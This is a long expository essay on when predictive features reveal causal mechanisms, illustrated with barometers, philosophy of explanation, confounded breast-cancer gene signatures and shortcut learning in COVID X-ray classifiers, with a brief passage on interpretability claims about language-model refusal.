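# When predictive features are evidence of a mechanism

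## Predicting, explaining and intervening

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not cause the storm. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle drop and also makes stormy weather likely. Pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather. Woodward (2007) presents this standard example from the philosophy of causation with atmospheric pressure as the common cause, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Statisticians also call such a factor a confounder.

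The same situation arises wherever people predict things from data. Biologists use gene activity to predict how long patients will live. Researchers use the numbers inside a language model, a program that generates text, to predict whether it will refuse a request. Some measurements that predict a result help produce it, while others only accompany it. Prediction is useful either way, and sailors were right to watch the barometer. But people go wrong when they assume that a measurement that predicts a result must also give them a way to control it or show how it comes about.

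A *feature* is any quantity that someone measures to predict something, such as a gene's expression, a patch of an image or the length of an answer. The *target* is what they want to predict. A feature is *predictive* if it improves prediction of the target on data that wasn't used to fit the model. The data must be separate because, with enough candidate features, a few will match almost any target by chance in the data used to fit the model. The *mechanism* is the parts and steps that produce the target. A feature is *explanatory* if it is part of the mechanism, so that changing it in the right way changes the target. An *intervention* sets a feature to some value from outside the system and lets the rest of the system respond.

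The phrase "in the right way" also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which traces this family of theories to the idea that causes are things one can use to change their effects. The phrase excludes some manipulations. Suppose an experimenter lowered the needle by lowering the air pressure over the whole region. Storms would become more likely, but not because of the needle, since pressure affects the weather independently of it. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on the needle affect the weather, if at all, only through the needle. Moving the needle with a finger meets that condition.

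### Three claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "barometer readings are important for storms". It could mean any of the following:

- The reading predicts storms.
- A trained forecasting model relies on the reading, so that changing the number that goes into the model changes the forecast that comes out.
- The reading helps produce storms.

A barometer reading predicts the weather but does not help produce it, and whether a model relies on the reading depends on the model. A model that also receives readings from a better instrument may give the barometer no weight, even though the barometer is still predictive on its own. A feature can also help produce a target without predicting it. Fires need oxygen, but every house contains oxygen, so its presence does not help an insurer predict which houses will burn.

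Naming the target clears up much of the confusion. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't change the weather, but it does change the forecast of a model that reads the needle. The needle is therefore explanatory for the forecast but only predictive for the storm. The target may be an outcome in the world, such as a storm or a patient's death, or a model's prediction of that outcome. It may also be a property of text that a language model generates, such as its length, its accuracy or whether it is a refusal.

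Generated text is a slightly unusual case because the language model's own computation is the mechanism that produces it. Saying that the model relies on an internal quantity therefore means much the same as saying that the quantity helps produce the text. But researchers often train a separate program to predict properties of the text from these internal quantities, and that program can rely on quantities the language model never uses.

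### Observing a value and setting it

In notation, $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of the target $Y$ among cases where the feature $X$ happens to have the value $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of $Y$ when someone intervenes to set $X$ to $x$. Here are invented counts for 1,000 days.

| Pressure | Needle | Days | Days with a storm | Share with a storm |
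|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Low | High | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| High | Low | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| High | High | 760 | 38 | 5% |

The needle is low on 220 days, and 110 of them have a storm, so $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low})$ is 50%. When the needle is high, 50 of 780 days have a storm, about 6%. The barometer predicts storms very well. Now suppose someone forces the needle down every day. Pressure is still low on 200 days and high on 800, and storms still depend on the pressure, so we expect 120 + 40 = 160 days with a storm. $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low}))$ is therefore 16%, and the probability is also 16% if someone forces the needle up.

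With $Z$ standing for the common cause, the two calculations are

$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X=x)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

and they differ only in the last factor. Seeing a low needle is news about the pressure, since 180 of the 220 low-needle days are low-pressure days. Forcing the needle is no news about the pressure, so the weights stay where they were. (The second formula holds only if $Z$ takes in every common cause of $X$ and $Y$.) A forced needle also stops being a predictor, which is a practical matter for anyone who finds a good indicator and then starts to push on it.

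The counts alone don't show that pressure moves the needle. Exactly the same 1,000 days could occur in a world where moving the needle changes the pressure and the pressure changes the weather. In that world, forcing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 50%. The 16% comes from the counts together with knowledge of how barometers work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the general point that a common cause with two effects can imply the same statistical relations as a chain of causes.

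Software that tries to learn causal direction from data alone runs into this difficulty. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes a method based on neural networks. For one true causal arrow, the method got the direction right in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what one can learn by observing. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone sets a variable to a particular value. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's storm, which came when the pressure was low, would still have come if the pressure had been high. Evidence at one level does not generally settle questions at the next.

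Knowing the effects of an intervention may only narrow the answer to a counterfactual question to a range. If nothing else influences both pressure and storms, setting the pressure low would produce storms on 60 days in 100, and setting it high would produce them on 5. Of the 60 days that are stormy under low pressure, between 0 and 8.3% (5 out of 60) would also have been stormy under high pressure, because all 5 of the high-pressure storms might have fallen on those same days, or none might have. Repeating the experiment does not narrow the range, since no single day can have both high and low pressure. Narrowing it requires a model of what else determines whether a storm breaks.

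*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to claims about language models. Its running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. The features are activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while processing a prompt.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal off that layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
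| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the result holds for new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave in, which change would have made it refuse? | That change would have brought a refusal in that run | Other prompts |

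A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, gives evidence only of association, however accurate it is. Overwriting activations gives evidence about interventions, as do ablation, which removes a feature from the activations, and steering, which adds or amplifies one. Counterfactual evidence is rare. According to Joshi and colleagues, most claims presented as counterfactual rest only on interventions, since a counterfactual also requires an account of what to hold fixed, which overwriting an activation does not supply.

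The same team took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the level of each method with the level of the language used to describe its results. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording above their evidence, 41.1% by one level and 12.4% by two. The figure is uncertain because language models did most of the rating, with people checking part of it, and agreement between the seven models that repeated the exercise was only moderate. It also depends heavily on reading a verb like "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, when many researchers use it loosely to mean "one can decode it from here". Accepting such conventional phrases lowers the share to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure to judge whether the findings are reliable. That seems right, and the figure is better evidence that a reader cannot infer from the verb which kind of experiment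 was done.

### Hempel's symmetry and its counterexamples

The most influential account of explanation in the mid-twentieth century left no gap between explaining and predicting. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deriving it by valid argument from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For example, we can derive Mars's position next month from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's current position and velocity. The same derivation is a prediction if made before the event and an explanation if made afterwards. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) gave deductive explanation and prediction this shared structure and treated the statistical kind in parallel, with high probability in place of certainty. On this view, understanding an event means seeing that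 the laws gave reason to expect it.

Philosophers then raised counterexamples to the thesis. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the derivation explains the shadow's length. One can also use the same law to derive the pole's height from the shadow, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man named John Jones takes birth control pills regularly. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so Jones does not. The argument is sound and its generalisation has no exceptions, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. The barometer is a counterexample to the other half of the thesis, since it can forecast the weather very well without explaining it.

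Salmon's first repair was to require that an explanatory factor change the probability of the outcome. This rules out the pills as an explanation, because a man's probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. But the requirement does not identify the direction of causation, as the two barometer worlds illustrate.

Hempel had defenders, including Angel, who in *Explanation and Prediction* called the reaction against the symmetry thesis a retrograde movement. Douglas takes a perhaps more durable position in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. Douglas thinks philosophers went too far in separating explanation from prediction, but does not revive the symmetry thesis. In this view, an explanation is a tool for generating new predictions, so one that yields none should arouse suspicion.

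Woodward starts instead from the question of what would have happened if things had been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An explanation of E gives the actual value of C and a relation between C and E that holds under such interventions, so that one can work out how E would have varied. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Jones's birth control pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't be pregnant without them either.

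On this account, whether a relation is explanatory depends partly on the range of interventions under which it holds. Hooke's law, on which a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension, holds under many interventions on the extension and is explanatory within that range, though it fails when someone stretches the spring until it breaks. The relation between a barometer's needle and a storm fails as soon as someone moves the needle by hand.

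Some philosophers object that interventionist theory doesn't specify what makes its claims about hypothetical interventions true, and interventionists have mostly declined to provide such an account. It is also hard to say what counts as a "possible" intervention when nobody can set the air pressure over a county. Actual interventions have practical limits too, because forcing a variable to take a value can push a system into states it would never otherwise enter.

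### Models built to predict

This debate had little effect on how people fit models to data, as Shmueli (2010) complains in *To Explain or to Predict?*. Shmueli, a statistician, separates two activities that use the same software. In explanatory modelling, the researcher fits a statistical model to test a causal theory. In predictive modelling, the researcher wants accurate values for new observations and can use any function that produces them. Shmueli worried mainly that whole disciplines assumed a well-supported causal model must also predict well. In a survey of 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals, Shmueli and a colleague found only 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, seven of which did proper predictive modelling or testing.

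Part of the reason that the two aims diverge is arithmetical. For a new case with feature value $x$, the expected squared error of a fitted model $\hat f$ is

$$E\{Y-\hat f(x)\}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and the last term, the estimation variance, comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to get the bias to zero, while someone who wants to predict minimises the sum of the three terms and accepts some bias if that lowers the variance by more.

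Leaving a real cause out of a model can improve its predictions. Suppose a treatment, coded +1 when patients receive it and −1 when they do not, affects an outcome so that $Y = X + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 100 and the treatment effect is the only thing to estimate. With 25 patients, the estimated effect has variance 100/25 = 4, so the correct model has an expected squared error of 104. A model that omits the treatment has a squared bias of 1 and no estimation variance, so its expected squared error is only 101. With 400 patients, the variance of the estimated effect falls to 0.25, and the correct model predicts better, with an error of 100.25 compared with 101. So a feature's absence from the best predictive model is weak evidence that the feature does nothing, especially when the sample is small.

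Shmueli still saw value in prediction. Predictive models can reveal patterns that no theory had suggested. They also provide a benchmark, because an explanatory model that falls far short of the best achievable accuracy has probably missed something. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) went further in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, arguing that psychology's near-total concern with causes had filled much of the field with intricate theories of mechanism that have little or unknown power to predict behaviour.

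*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) gave the opposite confusion its name. Researchers commit the fallacy when they use a model built for prediction as an explanation, without considering what was given up to make it predict well. Del Giudice gives two connected reasons why this goes wrong.

One is deliberate bias. Many methods shrink a model's coefficients or set most of them to zero, because simpler models often hold up better on new data. Such a method tends to return a short list of features whether or not the truth is short. Del Giudice's example is a 2019 study that told male from female brains by the shape of the cortex with 97% accuracy. Its authors went on to name the few regions where the main differences lie, but the classifier had a strong assumption of sparsity built into it, so a map with few regions was what one should expect. (Models with more parameters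 than data points can escape much of this bias, but then they are usually too tangled for anyone to read an explanation off them.)

The other reason is that many different models can predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. When two features are correlated, a model can use either one with little loss of accuracy, and small changes in the data may determine which it uses. In one analysis of brain volumes, five classifiers were between 86% and 90% accurate and their scores for individual people correlated at 0.87 on average, but the regions that appeared to matter varied substantially from one classifier to the next. The first version of that study presented this variation as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice considers this the same fallacy in reverse, since the regions would vary across models like these even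 if the underlying differences were perfectly stable. The researchers later revised part of their approach.

Del Giudice uses "explanation" more loosely than Woodward does, to include accurate description as well as causes. A model can therefore avoid both problems and still not show what an intervention would do. Models sometimes do avoid them, since a method that assumes few real effects can give an accurate description when there are few, and large samples weaken the bias. Comparing many equally accurate models also helps, because it shows which features a model can omit without losing accuracy. But all of these checks rely on associations. A variable can appear important merely because it was measured with less error than the variable that has the effect, and Del Giudice sees no remedy for that except explicit causal reasoning.

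## Why almost any set of genes predicts breast cancer survival

Cancer biologists can rarely experiment on people, so they study most mechanisms in mice or in cells grown in a dish. They then need to show that what they found also matters in patients. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, describe an argument that hundreds of studies have used for this purpose:

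1. Work out how a mechanism operates in a laboratory model.
2. Find genes whose expression changes when the mechanism changes. Expression is how much RNA cells make from a gene, and the resulting set of genes is called a *signature*.
3. Show that the signature's expression in patients' tumours predicts how long they live.

Researchers then conclude from such studies that the mechanism is important in human cancer. They have argued this way for stem cells, wound healing, lack of oxygen, and mutations in several different genes. Venet and colleagues asked whether these could all be major, independent drivers of breast cancer, or whether the signatures, like the barometer, predicted well because of a common cause.

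### Laughter, social defeat and random genes

Venet and colleagues used data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom had died by the end of the study. To test a signature, they computed its first principal component, the weighted combination of its genes' expression levels that varies most from patient to patient. They split the patients at the median of this score and compared survival in the two halves using a hazard ratio, the death rate in one half divided by the death rate in the other.

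"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" first tested three signatures that have no plausible connection to cancer, and all three predicted survival. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that other mice had bullied ("social defeat"), and one from skin fibroblasts, whose gene expression depends on their location in the body.

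Three examples could be a fluke, so the team tested 1,890 gene sets from a database covering all of biomedical science. About 67% of them predicted survival at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if gene sets were unrelated to survival. The many sets that came from cancer research don't explain this result, because the share rose to 77% when the team replaced each set with the same number of randomly chosen genes. Even at a much stricter threshold, p < 0.00001, 30% of the random sets predicted survival.

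The main test was of 47 published breast cancer signatures, each against 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Most of the signatures did predict survival, 42 of the 47. But 11 did worse than the median random set, and about 60% did not do significantly better than random sets, meaning that they failed to beat the best 5% of them. (The paper's abstract puts the number at 28, while its main text implies 29.)

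Larger sets predicted better. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant. The two largest signatures had 714 and 1,345 genes, and all 1,000 random sets of each size were significant. Even a single gene had a 26% chance of being significant.

These numbers undermine the third step of the argument. An ordinary p-value is calculated on the assumption that gene sets are unrelated to survival, which is false in breast cancer. A result that three out of four random gene sets would also produce is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Venet and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test whether a signature predicts better than random sets, which serve as negative controls.

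The pattern also appeared, in a weaker form, in a second group of nearly 400 patients and when the outcome was recurrence of the cancer instead of death. Between 45% and 56% of the sets from the database were significant in these analyses, compared with 67% in the original one. The published signatures did no better there, and only 29% to 35% beat the best 5% of random sets.

### Cell proliferation as a common cause

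Venet and colleagues propose that almost any set of genes predicts survival because of proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Doctors have known for decades that patients with fast-dividing breast tumours tend to do worse. Dividing cells also express thousands of genes differently from resting cells. A tumour's rate of division therefore affects much of its gene expression, so measuring almost any group of genes partly measures proliferation.

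To test this, the team needed a measure of proliferation that did not depend on the cancer data. They started from PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA and that pathologists use to estimate how many cells in a tissue are dividing. In a separate dataset of 36 tissues from healthy people, they ranked 13,077 genes by how closely their expression followed that of the PCNA gene. They called the top 1% (131 genes) the *meta-PCNA* signature. A tumour's meta-PCNA index is the median expression of those genes.

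The more strongly a published signature correlated with this index, the better it predicted survival. This correlation accounted for about 90% of the variation in hazard ratios across the 47 signatures ($R^2 = 0.9$).

A simplified calculation shows why large random sets do so well. Suppose that each gene's expression has a correlation of $r$ with proliferation and that the genes are otherwise independent of each other. The average of $k$ such genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

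$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

If each gene's correlation with proliferation, $r$, is 0.3, a single gene is a poor measure of proliferation, but the average of 10 genes has a correlation of 0.71 with it and the average of 100 genes has a correlation of 0.95. This is because the variation specific to each gene averages out, leaving the variation they share. In real tumours, some genes rise with proliferation, some fall and some do neither, but the first principal component can account for this by giving genes different weights and signs.

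The team then removed proliferation from the data. For each gene $i$, they fitted a straight line predicting its expression from the meta-PCNA index, and subtracted the part that the line predicted:

$$\tilde g_{ij} = g_{ij} - b_i\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the expression of gene $i$ in patient $j$, $m_j$ is that patient's index, $\bar m$ is the average index and $b_i$ is the slope of the line. After this adjustment, most of the signatures lost nearly all their ability to predict survival, though a few remained strong predictors. Any procedure that damages the data would also weaken predictions, so the team repeated the adjustment after shuffling the index values among the patients. The shuffled version did not affect the signatures' predictions, which suggests that the original adjustment weakened them by removing proliferation.

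Other researchers had tried to rule out proliferation as the explanation more simply, by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. This doesn't work well, because 58% of all the genes measured were significantly correlated with the meta-PCNA index, and most of them have no known role in cell division. When Venet and colleagues deleted the cell-cycle genes from a signature of embryonic stem cells, this removed the most strongly correlated genes, but the remaining ones were still far more correlated with the index than genes in general are.

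Deleting the proliferation genes from a signature can still weaken it. In *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues (2008) combined data on 2,833 breast tumours and found that nine well-known signatures predicted about equally well. They then split each signature into genes that correlated strongly with a proliferation marker and genes that did not. The proliferation genes alone did as well as the full signatures, and in one case better, while the remaining genes typically did worse. This is consistent with the results of Venet and colleagues, because a gene can correlate too weakly with proliferation to count as a proliferation gene and still add to the proliferation signal when it is averaged with others.

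None of this establishes that proliferation kills patients, and Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown it to be the driving force of the disease. Something else might make tumours both divide quickly and spread.

Adjusting for proliferation can show that a published signature's predictions depend on its link with proliferation, but not whether the mechanism behind the signature causes proliferation or results from it. Suppose a mutation shortens patients' lives by making cells divide faster. Its signature would stop predicting survival after the adjustment, even though the mutation is a cause of death. The signature of a harmless by-product of proliferation would also stop predicting survival.

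Some predictors carry information beyond proliferation. Wirapati and colleagues found that tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes still predicted outcomes after accounting for proliferation. Immune genes also help predict survival in patients whose tumours lack the oestrogen receptor, a protein that lets the hormone stimulate growth, or have extra copies of the gene for HER2, another growth receptor. A signature that works only by tracking proliferation may still be useful in the clinic if its predictions are accurate.

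### Different genes, equally good predictions

If thousands of genes carry the same signal, which ones go into a signature should be partly arbitrary. Researchers saw signs of this before they understood the reason. Two early studies of breast cancer listed 456 and 231 genes related to survival, and only 17 were on both lists.

The studies had used different patients and different equipment, which might have explained the disagreement. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) removed those differences by reanalysing one dataset of 96 patients with one method. One of the best-known signatures came from this dataset, a set of 70 genes that predicts whether a patient will develop metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) within five years. These were the 70 genes that ranked highest by correlation with the outcome.

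Ein-Dor and colleagues built new predictors from genes further down the ranking, using those ranked 71 to 140, then 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these sets predicted as well as the top 70, including the set ranked 701 to 770. The result also held across most ways of dividing the patients into a group for choosing genes and a group for testing. The team tried 1,000 divisions, and in more than 70% of them at least one lower-ranked set did as well as the top 70.

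The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were included. When the team repeatedly picked 77 of the 96 patients and made a new list each time, two lists shared an average of 33.7 genes, even though any two groups shared at least 58 patients. To imitate new groups of patients, the team then sampled with replacement, so the same patient could appear more than once. The average overlap fell to 12.2 genes out of 70.

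Almost any set of genes predicts breast cancer survival because many genes have similar correlations with the outcome. The significant genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.1, which is enough to move a gene hundreds of places up or down a ranking by correlation.

Signatures developed from more patients share more genes, but the overlap grows slowly. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets with 1,372 samples in total. Signatures developed from 600 samples still shared only about 17% of their genes on average. Yet even with 300 samples, different signatures gave the same prediction about 95% of the time. This is an extreme form of Breiman's Rashomon effect, because signatures that make nearly the same predictions could suggest different explanations.

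Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a gene's place on a prognostic list does not necessarily indicate its importance in the disease. A gene can also be important without making the list. NRAS and EZH2, which have known roles in making cancers more aggressive, ranked 260th and 92nd in this dataset, outside the top 70. To find drug targets, the team recommended searching the full list of survival-related genes, which in this case had 1,234 genes.

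### Substitutes with no known biology in common

Random gene sets may include some genes from the signature they are competing with, or genes that do similar work. A defender of a signature could therefore say that the random sets succeed because they accidentally capture the same mechanism. Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, set out to exclude this possibility for 48 signatures from the collection that Venet and colleagues had assembled. Their procedure works as follows:

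1. Start with all of the roughly 13,100 genes in the dataset and delete those in the signature.
2. Look up the signature's genes in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do, and list every biological process they take part in.
3. Delete all the other genes that take part in any of those processes, beginning with the most specific processes and moving on to the most general.
4. After each round of deletions, draw 1,000 random sets of the signature's size from the genes that are left, and test whether each set predicts survival.

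In one version, Manjang and colleagues also deleted 664 genes known to be related to proliferation. After all the deletions, the remaining genes shared no catalogued process with the signature. They call a random set that still predicts survival a *surrogate*.

They found surrogates for every signature. The share of random sets that predicted survival varied a lot between signatures and between rounds, but it ever fell below 5% for only five of the 48 signatures. For some, it never fell below 80%, even after a conservative correction for the number of tests. Deleting the proliferation genes didn't change the main result, and they got similar results in a larger Swedish dataset.

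They concluded from this that none of the 48 signatures has "a sensible biological interpretation". They also proposed their procedure as a general test, arguing that if it produces any surrogates for a signature, there is no point in discussing what the signature's genes do.

That conclusion is too strong. The surrogates show that predicting survival isn't enough to identify one signature as the right one, which is a serious problem for the three-step argument, but the signature's genes could still play a part in the disease. In the earlier example, a mutation makes cells divide faster and so shortens lives. Faster division would change the expression of thousands of genes, including many with no catalogued connection to the mutation, and random sets of those genes would predict survival. There would be just as many of these surrogates if the mutation occurred alongside fast division but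 did no harm, so finding them can't tell us whether the mutation shortens lives.

One of the 48 signatures, from Whitfield and colleagues, illustrates the problem. It consists of genes that switch on and off as cells divide. More than 80% of the random sets compared with it predicted survival, so it fails the proposed test badly. But if these signatures predict survival mostly by tracking cell division, then a signature made of cell-division genes has a very clear biological interpretation.

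The surrogates probably also work by tracking proliferation. Deleting 664 genes does not remove the signal if 58% of all genes carry it. Roughly 7,600 of the 13,100 genes in this dataset would be correlated with proliferation, leaving around 7,000 after the deletion. The other deletions remove many more genes, but they select genes by their catalogue entries, not by whether their expression follows proliferation. Unlike Venet and colleagues, Manjang and colleagues did not subtract the proliferation signal from the genes that remained. Without that step, "different biological processes" describes how the genes are catalogued better than why they predict survival.

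Manjang and colleagues also define surrogates too loosely. They describe surrogates as predicting as well as the original signature, but a random set qualifies if it reaches statistical significance, however narrowly. In a more demanding comparison by Venet and colleagues, about 40% of the published signatures outperformed nearly all of the random sets they were compared with.

### Prostate and pancreatic cancer

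Venet and colleagues studied breast cancer, and it's not obvious that the same result holds in other cancers. Manjang, Yli-Harja and colleagues (2021) applied the gene removal procedure to 32 published prostate cancer signatures, using 498 tumours, in *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer*. They ran the analysis on two versions of the data that differed only in how the raw measurements had been processed. In one version, 24 of the 32 signatures predicted whether the cancer would progress, and in the other, 22 did.

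The random sets did much worse than in breast cancer. In the first version of the data, the median random set was not significant for any of the 32 signatures, and in the second it was significant for only two. Manjang and colleagues still reached the same conclusion, because they could always find some random sets that predicted progression.

Part of their evidence for this is weak. They emphasise that, for every signature, at least 3% of the random sets were significant before correcting for the number of tests. But the threshold was p < 0.05, which 5% of sets unrelated to survival would be expected to pass by chance. Some sets remained significant after the correction, which is better evidence, although for some signatures fewer than 3% did.

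The published signatures fare worse against the best random sets. The top 3% of random sets outperformed 26 of the 32 signatures, again before the correction. Most of the signatures did better than a typical random set, so they seem to contain some information that a random choice of genes would not. But few beat random sets by enough for their success to be strong evidence about the particular genes they contain.

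Good random predictors seem to be rarer still in pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* tested more than 5 million random signatures, generated with the same steps that had produced its own 36-gene signature. Only 1,138, fewer than 1 in 4,000, predicted outcomes in all three of the patient groups used for this comparison, and none of those did so in a fourth. Requiring success in three groups is a stricter standard than Venet and colleagues used, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a successful prediction is stronger evidence about a set of genes in some diseases than in others, and that researchers need to measure how well random sets predict outcomes in each disease.

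### How signature authors have responded

Some researchers who develop signatures have defended them. Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, tested the 48 breast cancer signatures by shuffling the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times. Forty of the signatures predicted the real outcomes significantly better than the shuffled ones.

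Shuffling the outcomes answers a different question. It breaks every link between genes and survival, so it tests whether a signature is related to survival at all. Venet and colleagues had already agreed that most signatures are. Saberi Ansar and colleagues also report that most random signatures fail their test. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings, because an ordinary p-value tests the same hypothesis, that there is no relationship.

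In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) made a more substantial case. They had developed a 17-gene signature for tumours that have high levels of HER2 and lack the oestrogen receptor. They derived it from mouse tumours by looking for genes expressed differently in the small fraction of cells that can start a new tumour.

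Liu and colleagues first objected that Venet and colleagues had ignored direction. A theory about a mechanism normally predicts that more of it makes the outcome worse, but Venet and colleagues counted a random set as a success if it was related to survival in either direction. Liu and colleagues estimate that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random successes, and would halve it again for signatures that contain both genes that should go up and genes that should go down. The objection is fair, but random sets would still succeed too often. Halving 77% leaves about 38%, and halving it again leaves about 19%, which is nearly four times the 5% expected by chance at p < 0.05.

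Their other main objection was that a real signature should work in several groups of patients, while a random one that happens to work in one group should fail in others. The social defeat signature had a hazard ratio of 2.4 in the original data, where 1 means no difference. When they tested it on new patients, they got ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1.

But these new patients all had tumours with high levels of HER2. Wirapati and colleagues had found that such tumours nearly all proliferate quickly, and Venet and colleagues noted that proliferation predicts survival mainly in tumours *with* the oestrogen receptor. If the social defeat signature works by tracking proliferation, it should predict survival poorly in these patients. So its failure here fits the common-cause explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the original result was luck. Testing in several groups protects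 against chance findings, but it can't rule out a common cause that is present in every group.

Liu and colleagues also compared their own signature with random gene sets, as Venet and colleagues had recommended. Against 1,000 random sets with the same numbers of up and down genes, it ranked second in two analyses and twelfth in a third. Only 3.3% of the random sets had a significant hazard ratio above 2. This is good evidence that the 17 genes carry information that most gene sets lack, at least for this type of tumour.

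It is weaker evidence for the mechanism that the signature came from. Fewer than 5% of the cells in the sample meant to represent tumour-starting cells could start tumours. The comparison sample accidentally included immune cells and other supporting tissue, and several of the 17 genes are immune genes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this contamination helped make the signature robust. Their signature may therefore predict survival partly because it measures the immune response to a tumour, which is a plausible mechanism but not the one they set out to study.

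## Features created by how patients are sampled, measured and treated

How fast a tumour's cells divide is a fact about the tumour, but many other features predict medical outcomes because of something outside the patient's body, such as which hospital supplied an X-ray, how a program adjusted the measurements, or how worried a doctor was. A feature is a *shortcut* if it predicts the label (the recorded answer that a model learns to predict) only because of how people collected or processed the data. Features that reflect medical care are harder to classify, because care affects what happens to patients.

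### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) built detectors the same way and investigated what the detectors relied on.

The earlier groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, and DeGrave and colleagues copied this in their first dataset. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. If each arrow means "influences", the situation looks like this:

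> disease → inclusion in the dataset ← hospital → appearance of the image

Whether an image entered the dataset depended on both the disease and the hospital, because the researchers took patients with COVID from one source and patients without it from the other. Within the dataset, anything that reveals the source therefore also reveals the diagnosis, even though the disease and the hospital have no direct causal link. Because this association comes from selection, it exists only in the selected data, whereas air pressure links a barometer's needle to the weather wherever there are barometers.

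Suppose hospital A prints a certain style of letter "R" on 90% of its X-rays and hospital B prints it on 10%. The letter is unrelated to COVID within each hospital. If a dataset combines 100 COVID-positive images from A with 100 negative images from B, the letter appears on 90 of the positive images and 10 of the negative ones, so 90% of the images with the letter are positive.

DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They also built a second dataset using only images from the Valencia region of Spain, and tested each detector on both datasets.

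| Source of the training images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital, papers and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first detector's margin above chance fell by about half, from 0.49 on familiar sources to 0.26 on unfamiliar ones. The detector trained on the Spanish dataset did even worse on other sources, although the team had expected that dataset to contain fewer shortcuts. The dataset's negative images came from one hospital, while its positive images came from several hospitals and a different period.

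Accuracy can also fall when a detector has learned real signs of the disease. Images in scientific papers probably show unusually clear cases, so a detector trained on them might struggle with milder ones. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID. The accuracy gap remained, and simpler models did no better.

The team then used saliency maps to look for the features responsible. Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution that scores how much each part of the input contributes to a model's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

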